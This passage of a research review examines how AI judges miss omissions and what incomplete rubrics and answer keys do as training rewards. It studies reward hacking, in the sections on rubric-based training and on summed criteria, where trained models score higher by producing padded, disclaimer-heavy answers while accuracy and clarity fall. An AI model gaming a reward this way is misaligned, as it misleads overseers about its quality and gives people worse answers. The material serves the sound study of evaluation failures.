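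Madhwal and colleagues did something similar with "hops", the single steps that lead from one fact to the next. They had Qwen2.5-72B write its own decompositions, which covered 86.9% of the hops in the checked versions. They reviewed 120 of these decompositions by hand and judged 103 (86%) valid. The 86.9% is a share of hops, while the 86% is a share of whole decompositions. If every question had three hops and the model missed hops independently, 86.9% coverage would leave about 66% of decompositions complete. The share judged valid was higher, perhaps partly because the automatic comparison failed to recognize some valid paraphrases.

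Scores for retrieved material depend heavily on what the material is checked for. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), the material retrieved for one set of questions contained the final answer 81.0% of the time, but contained everything needed to derive that answer only 66.0% of the time.

A question missing from the reference list can't improve a system's score. Against a reference list of price, accuracy and training, the hospital committee's three questions would score 100%. A system that also asked about alarms would get no credit for that question. It would also score lower on precision, which Madhwal and colleagues report as well and which is the share of a system's questions that match the reference. Rubrics used as training rewards have the same limitation.

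Roy Dipta and Ferraro's list has a further limit: it only splits up the claim itself, so it can miss unstated assumptions. In their example, a model checking the claim that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928 might ask which Bollywood movie won, assuming that there were Oscars that year, when the first were in 1929. Their system therefore adds a step that looks for such assumptions and turns them into questions.

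The extra step of looking for hidden assumptions helped very little. Compared with only splitting the claim into questions, it changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points across nine combinations of dataset and prompt. Either few claims contained a hidden assumption that mattered, or the model didn't find or use it. Hidden assumptions are among the easier omissions to find because the wording of the claim points to them. The wording wouldn't show, for example, that a study the claim relies on has been retracted.

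Covering a good list of subquestions is still worthwhile. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested systems that search repeatedly while answering scientific questions. Among questions for which the retrieved evidence was weak, accuracy was 66.7% when the search had found something on at least 80% of the required steps and 30.6% when it had covered fewer. A reader who saw only the correct answers from the second group would not have known that the search had missed any steps.

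## Controlled tests of AI judges on material with parts removed

A reference list can reveal a gap in a decomposition only if the list is complete. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with complete material, deleting a chosen part, and asking a judge about the rest. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 tested AI judges this way. All five also inserted wrong or out-of-place material to see whether judges find it more easily than omissions.

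A detection rate means little on its own, because a judge that objects to everything finds every omission. OpenAI's o3 model came close to this in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), where it found every omission in a mental-health chatbot's replies, but only 18.6% of its warnings were correct. The important measure is how much more often a judge objects to incomplete material than to complete material.

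### Deleted lines, with the original alongside

The easiest kind of test gives the judge both the original and the shortened text. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes). They showed 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could solve all 4,302 items.

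The models did much worse than that. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and names few lines that aren't missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests.

For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and pull requests and asked three models to find them. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. They scored 56.9% lower on average at finding deletions. The comparison favors insertions, though, because a line from *Harry Potter* stands out in code even without reference to the original.

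Newer models do better on part of this test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a project on making AI evaluations easier to reproduce, includes a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. On pull requests, it scored 44.7% with the original prompts and 23.4% with prompts based on a standardized description of the task. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet, so they may do better on pull requests too.

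High scores on this benchmark would be weak evidence that a judge can find gaps in a decomposition. Fu and colleagues tested only deleted text and warn that a model could solve their benchmark and still overlook missing reasoning steps or evidence. The judge also had the original text, whereas the hospital committee had no complete list of questions to compare with its own.

### Deleted steps in a worked solution

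In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested AI judges without showing them the original solutions. They started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems in which human reviewers had marked every step correct. In one test they replaced a single step with a plausible but illogical one and asked three AI judges whether it followed from the steps before it. In another they deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked for a completeness score from 0 to 4. A typical solution had 13 steps, and the heaviest deletion removed six of them.

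| Judge | Illogical steps caught | Correct steps wrongly flagged | Completeness score with 70% of middle steps gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 2.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 3.29 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 2.91 |

The reference score for the last column was 2.17, so the judges' scores were about 0.7 to 1.1 points too high. Larger deletions did lower the scores, with o4-mini's average falling from 3.75 to 2.91. But the judges were poor at telling which solutions were more complete, since the correlation between their scores and the reference scores never exceeded 0.33.

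The judges were worse at finding errors in a harder setting than in the first two columns. When they had to find the faulty step in a whole solution, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of flawless ones.

The gap between the two kinds of flaw is also hard to measure from this study, because one test used yes-or-no answers and the other used scores. GPT-4.1 gave the reference scores after seeing the deleted steps, and they were still above half marks. Mittal and Arike chose the deletions at random, so some of the missing steps were probably routine algebra that any reader could fill in.

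A judge in a step-level check says whether the answer follows, but doesn't score completeness. Madiraju (2026) asked four small open models the same question in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*. Each judge saw worked solutions in three versions: intact, with a required calculation deleted, and with an invented supporting fact. The table shows how often each judge called a solution invalid.

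| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges therefore passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a missing step. Many of those passes may have been correct. Madiraju points out that the judges were asked whether the answer follows, not whether the solution shows every step, and a reader can infer some deleted steps from the rest. Similarly, the strong model in An and colleagues' test could do a missing step itself. The pass rates show that the judges were insensitive to missing steps, but not that they accepted bad reasoning.

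The smaller Qwen model answered "valid" to 148 of 150 items, so its results can't show whether it has particular trouble with omissions. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma model did not simply approve everything, since it flagged invented facts about six times as often as deleted steps. Madiraju had predicted the opposite, that judges would be more lenient towards invented support than towards gaps.

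### Missing entries in an answer key

A list of acceptable answers is more like a list of subquestions than a proof is, because a reviewer has to name a missing item to repair it. Chen and colleagues had a model review 240 answer keys, each listing English words that can carry a given meaning. They left each key intact in one version, added two wrong words in another, and deleted two right words in a third. The model could propose words to remove and words to add.

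The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model found 71% of the planted wrong words but only 10% of the deleted ones, and the 14-billion-parameter model found 86% and 15%. The 72-billion-parameter model found 38% of the deleted words, but it proposed about 5.5 more words for every key that was already complete, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models. Some of those proposals may have been good synonyms that the reference dictionary lacks.

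To rule out this kind of ambiguity, Chen and colleagues ran the same test on lists with a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". The reviewer saw the rule and all 15 candidate words, so it could find a missing entry by checking each word. This time the reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which also repeated the synonym test.

| List | Planted error | Errors found | Correct lists given the same kind of edit | Difference |
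|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Wrong entry | 94% | 64% | +30 points |
| Rule-based | Missing entry | 64% | 54% | +9 points |
| Synonyms | Wrong entry | 86% | 65% | +20 points |
| Synonyms | Missing entry | 57% | 84% | −27 points |

GPT-5.1's raw detection rate was only about one and a half times as high for wrong entries as for missing ones, but it also proposed changes to most of the correct lists. After Chen and colleagues subtract those false alarms, 30 points remain for wrong entries on the rule-based lists and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points could be chance.

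The subtraction is a harsh correction because it compares how often GPT-5.1 named the exact missing word with how often it added any word to a complete list. A score of −27 doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 did worse than guessing, since a reviewer that added words at random would rarely name the right one. But it does show that a proposed addition was a poor sign that anything was missing.

The impossibility result in the same paper doesn't explain these failures, because it applies to reviewers who can't examine every candidate. GPT-5.1 had only 15 candidates, all on the page.

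### Facts missing from a medical note

The largest controlled comparison uses notes of medical consultations. Fox and colleagues first tried to use notes written by clinicians as the complete versions, but all 98 that they audited differed from the transcript of the consultation in at least one way that mattered. They therefore built their own pairs of notes:

1. An AI model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and three AI critics audited the list.
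2. The researchers used the list to correct the clinician's note, which became the clean version.
3. They made a flawed twin by removing one fact, or by adding or altering something.
4. For removals, a panel of models from different developers checked that the fact was really gone and that the note still read naturally.

Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the fourth step. The others failed mostly because medical notes repeat themselves and the fact still appeared elsewhere. To check the first step, Fox and colleagues ran the extraction on consultations whose facts people had already written down, and it recovered 646 of 650.

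The final test set had 293 pairs of notes with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration. The judge read the transcript and scored each note. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and judged each note either once or eight times. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

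The lowest omission scores are partly due to the instructions, since half of the designs did not include an instruction to check for missing information. But the four that did scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations.

Some of the omissions were also excusable. In 57 pairs the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, and a good note can leave out minor details. The best design scored 0.69 on pairs where the fact was completely gone and 0.68 on pairs where it was clinically critical, which is better than chance but well below its 0.94 on added or altered content.

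In practice, a judge sees one note without a second version to compare it with. Two of the designs that asked about missing information flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance.

A Gemini model showed a similar gap. The two designs tested scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. Gemini was still more useful than the other model on single notes, where one design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of the clean ones. How well a judge detects omissions therefore depends on the model, although both models did worse on omissions than on other errors.

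All the pairs with added or altered content came from an earlier version of the benchmark, while most of the omission pairs were new, which weakens the comparison. Fox and colleagues checked this by using only the new omission pairs, and the gap grew slightly. The best design also scored 0.83 on separate clinical texts in which physicians had labeled the errors, so it can spot wrong statements outside the researchers' own notes.

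### Why judges miss omissions

Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss deletions because transformers give different weights to different positions in their input, and a deleted line has no position to weight. To test this, the researchers put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

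This is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks, because a marker would help a person too, by showing where lines are missing and how many. Claude 4 Sonnet also scored nearly perfectly on poems and number sequences without markers, so the difficulty isn't a fixed limit for this simple kind of omission.

Fox and colleagues make a broader argument that doesn't depend on the details of transformers. A judge can compare a wrong statement with the transcript, but to catch an omission it must first identify a fact that might be missing, then look for it in the note and decide whether it matters. This fits their finding that judges improved when given specific facts to look up.

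Response bias is another possible cause. A judge that tends to approve, such as the smaller Qwen model, misses omissions along with every other kind of error. That probably explains some of the very high pass rates, but not the difference between omissions and other errors. In the medical test, the same judge scores both notes in a pair, so being equally lenient toward both does not affect the comparison. Madiraju's largest judge also rejected many solutions with invented facts while passing nearly all of those with deleted steps.

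Question wording matters more, though its effect varies. Fox and colleagues tested a judge from their own company's product whose prompt said "omissions are NOT errors". When they deleted that line, detection on single notes fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%, with false alarms steady at 12.1%, but the judge still missed about three omissions in four. On code, the two sets of prompts in the *Croissant Tasks* rerun produced scores that differed by a factor of nearly two. A poor result with one prompt therefore doesn't show what a model could do with another.

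The amount of reasoning may matter as much as the prompt's wording. Fox and colleagues ran their eight designs with no reasoning before the answer, to match the cost and speed that companies usually accept. With a prompt that told the judge to list the facts first, the paired score on omissions rose from 0.55 to 0.67 when they let the judge reason. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had to write the rule-based lists itself, and its F1 score was 67% without reasoning and 98% with it. A reviewer that can write the full list can compare it with the one under review, so the failure on those lists may largely disappear when a model is allowed to reason.

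The results best fit the explanation that judges miss omissions because there is nothing to point at, but the size of the gap between catching omissions and catching errors depends heavily on the prompt, the model and how much reasoning it can do. The studies also made some errors easy to spot, such as the *Harry Potter* lines, which widens the gap for reasons that have little to do with omissions.

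### Omissions that would reverse the conclusion

None of the five studies tests the alarm case directly. AbsenceBench deletes lines from texts that mostly contain no argument. The steps deleted from the mathematical solutions supported the conclusion, whereas a defeater would overturn it. A missing word in an answer key makes the key wrong, but the remaining words don't support a conclusion that the missing word would overturn.

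The test on medical notes comes closest to the pump decision. One flawed note omitted the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. If a doctor relied on that note to prescribe clindamycin, the allergy would be a missing defeater, because everything else in the note could be true and support the prescription. But the judge in this test also had the transcript, which mentions the allergy, and a judge of the pump decision would have no such source.

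Misinformation researchers study omissions that change what a reader should conclude. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally leaves out details that would significantly alter its meaning. One example is a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's digital census, which omits that the government would provide them. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that a fact-checker should also object to a literally true sentence if it leads readers to a false inference. For instance, saying that a couple fought and then broke up suggests that the fight caused the breakup, even if one of them had already decided to leave. Unlike a fact-checker, a judge in a step-level check normally can't look for outside evidence.

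Judges could do worse at detecting missing defeaters than they did in the tests above, because they would have no source and the remaining subanswers would support the conclusion. They could also do better, because a fact that reverses a decision may come to mind more easily than a randomly chosen line of algebra, and a strong model may know more about hospital equipment than the committee does. In Fox and colleagues' test, the best design scored modestly higher on critical facts (0.68) than on peripheral ones (0.57).

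Such a test is also harder to build. Researchers can be sure that a poem is complete before they delete a line, and they can check a transcript for the facts a patient mentioned. For a real purchase, they could delete the question about alarms from the list of questions and see whether a judge asks for it, but they would struggle to measure false positives because nobody can be certain that the original list was complete. If the judge asked about spare parts instead, it might have found an omission that the researchers had missed.

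## Training runs and field records with incomplete checklists

The judges in those tests reviewed fixed material. When a checklist is used as a reward, the material changes, because training pushes the model towards answers that score well. An item missing from the checklist can then do more damage than in a single review.

### Why optimization makes an omission worse

The estimate of 0.86 for pump B assumed that 10% of pumps with three yes answers have incompatible alarms. That may be right for makers who have never seen the committee's questions. But if the hospital publishes the questions and buys hundreds of pumps, a maker can leave out the part that connects its alarms to the ward's monitors and use the savings to cut the price. If half the pumps with three yes answers end up with incompatible alarms, only 50% of them will be good purchases (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05), even though every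 subanswer is still true.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but an AI system pursues a score that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The system keeps raising the score as far as it can, and if it settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower a missing attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the score includes, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

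Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and they want the total of the four to be high. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The score counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With starting values chosen for illustration and a minimum of zero for each attribute, optimization could go like this:

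| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Total the designers care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the total rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below 16. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculation, the gains also eventually turned into losses, whichever two attributes they put in the score. The designers could benefit from the incomplete score by stopping partway, but they can't tell from the score when to stop.

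The loss in the table is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions for losses of any size:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact.)
- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete score eventually causes any given amount of harm, provided the missing attribute can fall low enough to cause it. Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if attributes have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit is worth less and less relative to the resources it requires.

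If the system leaves the missing attributes alone, the theorem no longer applies, and with a suitably chosen score, every gain in the score is a real gain. The person can also benefit by regularly replacing the score with one that lists whatever matters most at the time, as long as the system works slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. But the person in this model knows everything they care about, and their only problem is that it doesn't all fit in the score. A committee that has never thought of alarms wouldn't know to add them at the next update, unless it had noticed some harm by then.

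The theorem describes where optimization ends, but a real training run may stop long before that. We need experiments to find out whether a run stops before or after true quality starts to fall.

### Medical answers trained on a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions that each came with their own rubric. An AI verifier decided whether an answer met each criterion. In the general form of the reward, criteria for desirable features have positive weights and criteria for faults have negative ones:

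reward = (weights of desirable features present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

The formula adds up the absolute values of the weights. For example, a rubric might have a weight of 5 for naming the likely cause, 3 for advising a doctor's visit and −2 for recommending needless surgery. An answer that names the cause, doesn't mention a doctor and doesn't recommend surgery scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. In the data for these runs every weight was positive, so a fault lowered the score only if some criterion required its absence.

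A rubric-based reward can go wrong because the verifier credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues used two comparisons to separate these problems.

Three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers to measure verifier error. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward kept climbing while the stronger judges' score levelled off. Early in the medical run, all three judges rejected 39% of the credit the model had newly earned, and by the end they rejected 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The verifiers often passed an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

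For the medical run with the stronger verifier, the three strong judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it, to measure gaps in the rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. Both comparisons produced a clear winner on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, and the opposite happened on 8.

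The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting is a reason. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, which penalize errors or unwanted content, made up 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6%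 to 60.4%, and a model can add a disclaimer to almost any answer. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and contain more claims, including more incorrect ones. The researchers didn't retrain the model with a better-balanced rubric, so they can't conclude that the imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each setup only once, and the verdicts without a rubric came from AI judges. Any preference those judges share for short answers would exaggerate the decline.

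A stronger verifier, which checked each item more accurately, removed over half of the decline in ratings for both medical and science answers, but the original model still had higher ratings. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating of medical answers fell by 2.26 points with the weaker verifier and by 0.95 with the stronger one. For science answers, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points.

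### Missing criteria or a bad way of adding them up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal in newer Qwen3 models and gives evidence that gaps in the rubric don't fully explain it. After training on medical rubrics, the smaller model's score on criteria of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in verbose text.

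The researchers then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the reward combined them. In an ordinary weighted sum, an answer that misses the crucial decision can make up the points with easy items. When a group of criteria counted only if the answer met all of them, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Scoring the whole list with one overall judgement recovered nearly 40% of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter had almost no effect, which is evidence against length alone being the cause.

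Part of the decline therefore came from summing the scores and not from missing criteria. A hospital that scored pumps by adding up points could make the same mistake even if its list included alarms, because a low price could outweigh an alarm nobody can hear.

A test on unchanged rubrics shows both problems. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Harmless rewording moved it by about one point. Adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points, because the list had no criterion forbidding such a test. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, although the recommendation was on the list. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised it by 7.3 points. The researchers' repair, which also adds explicit grounds for failure, recovered somewhat more than a third of the loss.

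The reversal didn't appear in every subject. In writing tasks, two AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's answers, and they also leaned towards them in dialogue. The judges disagreed on science questions. Extra material may do less harm in a story than in an answer to a worried parent, but the paper's experiments don't establish why the results differ by subject.

### Answer keys as rewards

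When a rubric is missing an item, bad answers can earn rewards. A missing entry in an answer key instead denies rewards to good answers. To test the effect of incomplete keys, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B write answer keys, then trained a smaller Qwen model with rewards from either those keys or reference keys, keeping everything else the same.

In one task, the model had to name a number that fit a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. A program can test every number from 1 to 100, so the full set of correct answers is known. In the other task, the model had to name a word with a given meaning. The reference answers came from WordNet, a dictionary database that lacks some synonyms.

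| | Number task | Word task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the model-written keys included | 93% | 51% |
| Accuracy before training | 88.8% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy after training on model-written keys | 95.3% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy after training on reference keys | 97.2% | 91.1% |
| Cost of using model-written keys | 1.9 points | 18.5 points |

The reference keys did better in all six pairs of runs on each task, though in one pair on the number task the difference was only about a tenth of a point. The 1.9-point loss is the cleaner estimate, but it comes from keys that were nearly complete. The 18.5-point loss is partly an artifact of scoring, because the evaluation counted a word as correct only if WordNet listed it, and one of the two models had trained on that list.

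Neither figure measures omissions alone, because the model-written keys also contained wrong answers. Before training, about a quarter of the words that earned a reward in the word task weren't in the reference. Omissions did less harm than one might expect from the 51% in the table, because the model mostly gave common words that the keys included. After training, only about 12% of its correct answers went unrewarded. Chen and colleagues attribute more of the damage to wrong entries than to omissions. They had predicted that training would eliminate correct answers missing from the keys, but it didn't in these short runs.

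In the main runs, the flawed keys still improved the model, unlike the rubrics in the medical experiments. But training a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, on the model-written keys lowered its accuracy on the word task from 74.0% to 70.1%, while training on the reference keys raised it to 96.6%. This comparison rests on three runs and has the same scoring problem, but it shows that an imperfect key can make a stronger model worse.

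Someone who watched only the reward from the flawed answer keys would have seen the smaller model improve, but not the 18.5 points it could have gained. Correct answers missing from the keys are scored as wrong, so the reward can't show that they are missing.

### Omissions in AI-written clinical notes

Researchers set up all of these training runs. Records from products show how often omissions occur outside such experiments, although they rarely say whether anybody had checked the work and passed it. Clinical notes have the best records. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, a companion to their tests of AI judges, give the figures behind the range of 54% to 86.3% from three human audits:

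- In Biro and colleagues' audit of two commercial products, omissions were 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's.
- Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated visits to five products, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions.
- Kernberg and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts, and 86.3% of the errors were omissions.

These percentages are shares of errors, so they don't show how often a note lacks something. A product with few errors, most of them omissions, could omit less than a product with many errors of every kind. In a fourth study, by Taylor and colleagues, physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes in a real-world pilot and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them.

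Fox and colleagues then did their own count of errors by three commercial AI scribes. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched every note twelve times for possible errors, and two models from different developers tried to refute each of the 5,898 that seemed important enough to review. A third model decided whenever those two disagreed.

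The process left 618 verified findings, including some duplicates where different searches found the same error. There were findings in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The share fell to 24.8% after excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a product with access to the patient's record might have avoided. Two clinicians checked samples of the findings and upheld 32 of 33.

One product's notes often left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained the resulting advice without the diagnosis. Another note recorded a prescription but not the patient's allergy status, although the clinician had asked about allergies and the patient had answered. A doctor who later checked only whether the prescription suited the recorded illness could approve it without learning of an allergy.

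Omissions were 23.1% of the census findings, far below the shares in the human audits. Fox and colleagues argue that published audits may differ because their reviewers apply different standards. To show how much a standard can matter, they had the same model review 1,295 of the possible errors under two instructions. When told to reject any finding it could defensibly reject, the model upheld 9.3%. When told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it upheld 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one error was 27.8% under the first instruction and 96.5% under the second.

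The standard explains less about omissions in particular. They stayed between 22% and 34% of the upheld findings across the four review methods that Fox and colleagues compared, well short of the 54% in human audits. The search probably matters more, because only one of the eleven targeted searches looked for omissions. It supplied about 22% of the candidates, while the other ten looked for wrong, invented or misplaced content. Omissions appeared in 15.4% of notes in the census, close to the 18% in Taylor and colleagues' pilot, and this measure doesn't depend on the mix of errors.

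The census suggests that roughly one AI-written note in six or seven lacks a fact that a strict reviewer thinks it should contain. It doesn't show whether a step-level check would have caught these omissions, because the notes came straight from the products and no clinician had reviewed or signed them. Even a record of errors in signed notes would show only that the signing doctor had missed them. To count omissions that had passed every step-level check, a hospital would also need to know what each reviewer saw, which question they answered and what they decided, and none of these audits includes that information.

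### Answer keys for school tests

One field record does include a review before the errors were counted. Chen and colleagues ran a system that produced school test questions, and they analyzed 43,227 scored items written by ten language models. Each fill-in-the-blank question needed a list of every acceptable answer. An AI review challenged each draft list and tried to correct it.

A commercial automated grader then judged the finished items. Of 2,586 fill-in-the-blank items that failed, it attributed 316 failures to correct answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in the key. Omissions outnumbered wrong entries for all ten models. Over successive rounds of review, wrong entries decreased and omissions increased. This fits the earlier experiments in which AI reviewers spotted wrong entries more easily than missing ones.

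The ratio is unreliable, and Chen and colleagues say it shows only a direction. When they reran the same grader, it repeated its failing verdicts on fill-in-the-blank items 25% of the time and its passing verdicts at least 95% of the time. A grader can also inflate the number of omissions by accepting doubtful synonyms and then counting them as missing from the key. The record doesn't show how often this happened.

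The review wasn't a step-level check either, so the record shows only that omissions can survive a review meant to correct the list.

Chen and colleagues propose testing the ten-to-one ratio by having people classify 50 to 100 of the failures as missing answers, wrong answers or neither, without seeing the grader's explanation. The researchers have released the materials but haven't reported a result.

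## Trials of remedies, from asking "is anything missing?" to listing first

The easiest remedy is to add a sufficiency question. Once the reviewer has checked the three subanswers about pump B, the committee can ask whether the subquestions leave out anything that could change the decision. Most of the evidence on how AI judges handle such questions comes from Fox and colleagues, whose judges had an easier job than the pump reviewer. They read the transcript of a consultation next to the medical note, so they could see every fact that the note might lack.

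### Asking whether anything is missing

Fox and colleagues built their eight judge designs so that they could change one thing at a time. The table shows the effect of each change. The paired score compares each flawed note with its complete counterpart, and a score of 0.5 is chance level. The last two columns give the range across four designs before and after the change.

| Change | Average gain in paired score | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
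|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the judge to look for missing facts as well as errors | +0.05 | 1.0–9.6% → 4.7–42.3% | 1.5–8.9% → 5.7–32.1% |
| Ask for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no | +0.05 | 9.6–42.3% → 1.0–8.3% | 7.4–32.1% → 1.5–6.5% |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | +0.04 | 1.0–40.3% → 2.4–42.3% | 1.5–31.8% → 2.1–32.1% |

The two right-hand columns rise and fall together. When the prompt mentioned missing facts, the judges flagged more notes, both incomplete and complete. When they gave scores, they flagged fewer of both. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if the judge flags incomplete notes clearly more often than complete ones while flagging at most 10% of the complete ones. None of the eight designs met both conditions.

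A test on other medical texts shows the same effect more clearly. Physicians had labeled the errors in these texts, and none was an omission. Adding an instruction to check for completeness still made the judge more likely to flag texts in general. The share it flagged rose from 87.8% to 96.8% for faulty texts and from 52.8% to 72.9% for error-free texts.

Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that tries a prompt on examples, has a model study the mistakes, rewrites the prompt and keeps the rewrites that score better. Its best rewrite for the strongest plain judge looked like an improvement on the 20 consultations used to select it, but on 47 new ones the paired score rose by 0.004, far less than the variation between repeat runs.

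Madiraju tested a related instruction, which told a small Gemma model to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. The model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, so it shows only that such an instruction can do harm.

Two results suggest that the plain question may work better with judges that can reason, which those in the eight designs couldn't. Reasoning raised the paired score of a plain completeness prompt from 0.57 to 0.67, though Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the prompt could then flag single notes reliably. The Gemini judge, which did better on single notes, can't run without reasoning. So the eight designs may have failed as much because their judges didn't reason as because of the question.

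The more important gap is that all these judges had the transcript. Neither Ought nor Fox and colleagues ran the trial most relevant to pump B, in which judges evaluate a claim tree without seeing the source and only half of them get a sufficiency question.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues think the open question fails because it gives a judge nothing to look up. They therefore replaced it with many questions that do, in four steps:

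1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another call removes facts that the transcript doesn't support and facts that appear twice, and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The model in step 1 is not given the note. This matters because Elasky and colleagues found in their debates that AI critics often adopt a proposer's view of the problem if they read its work first.

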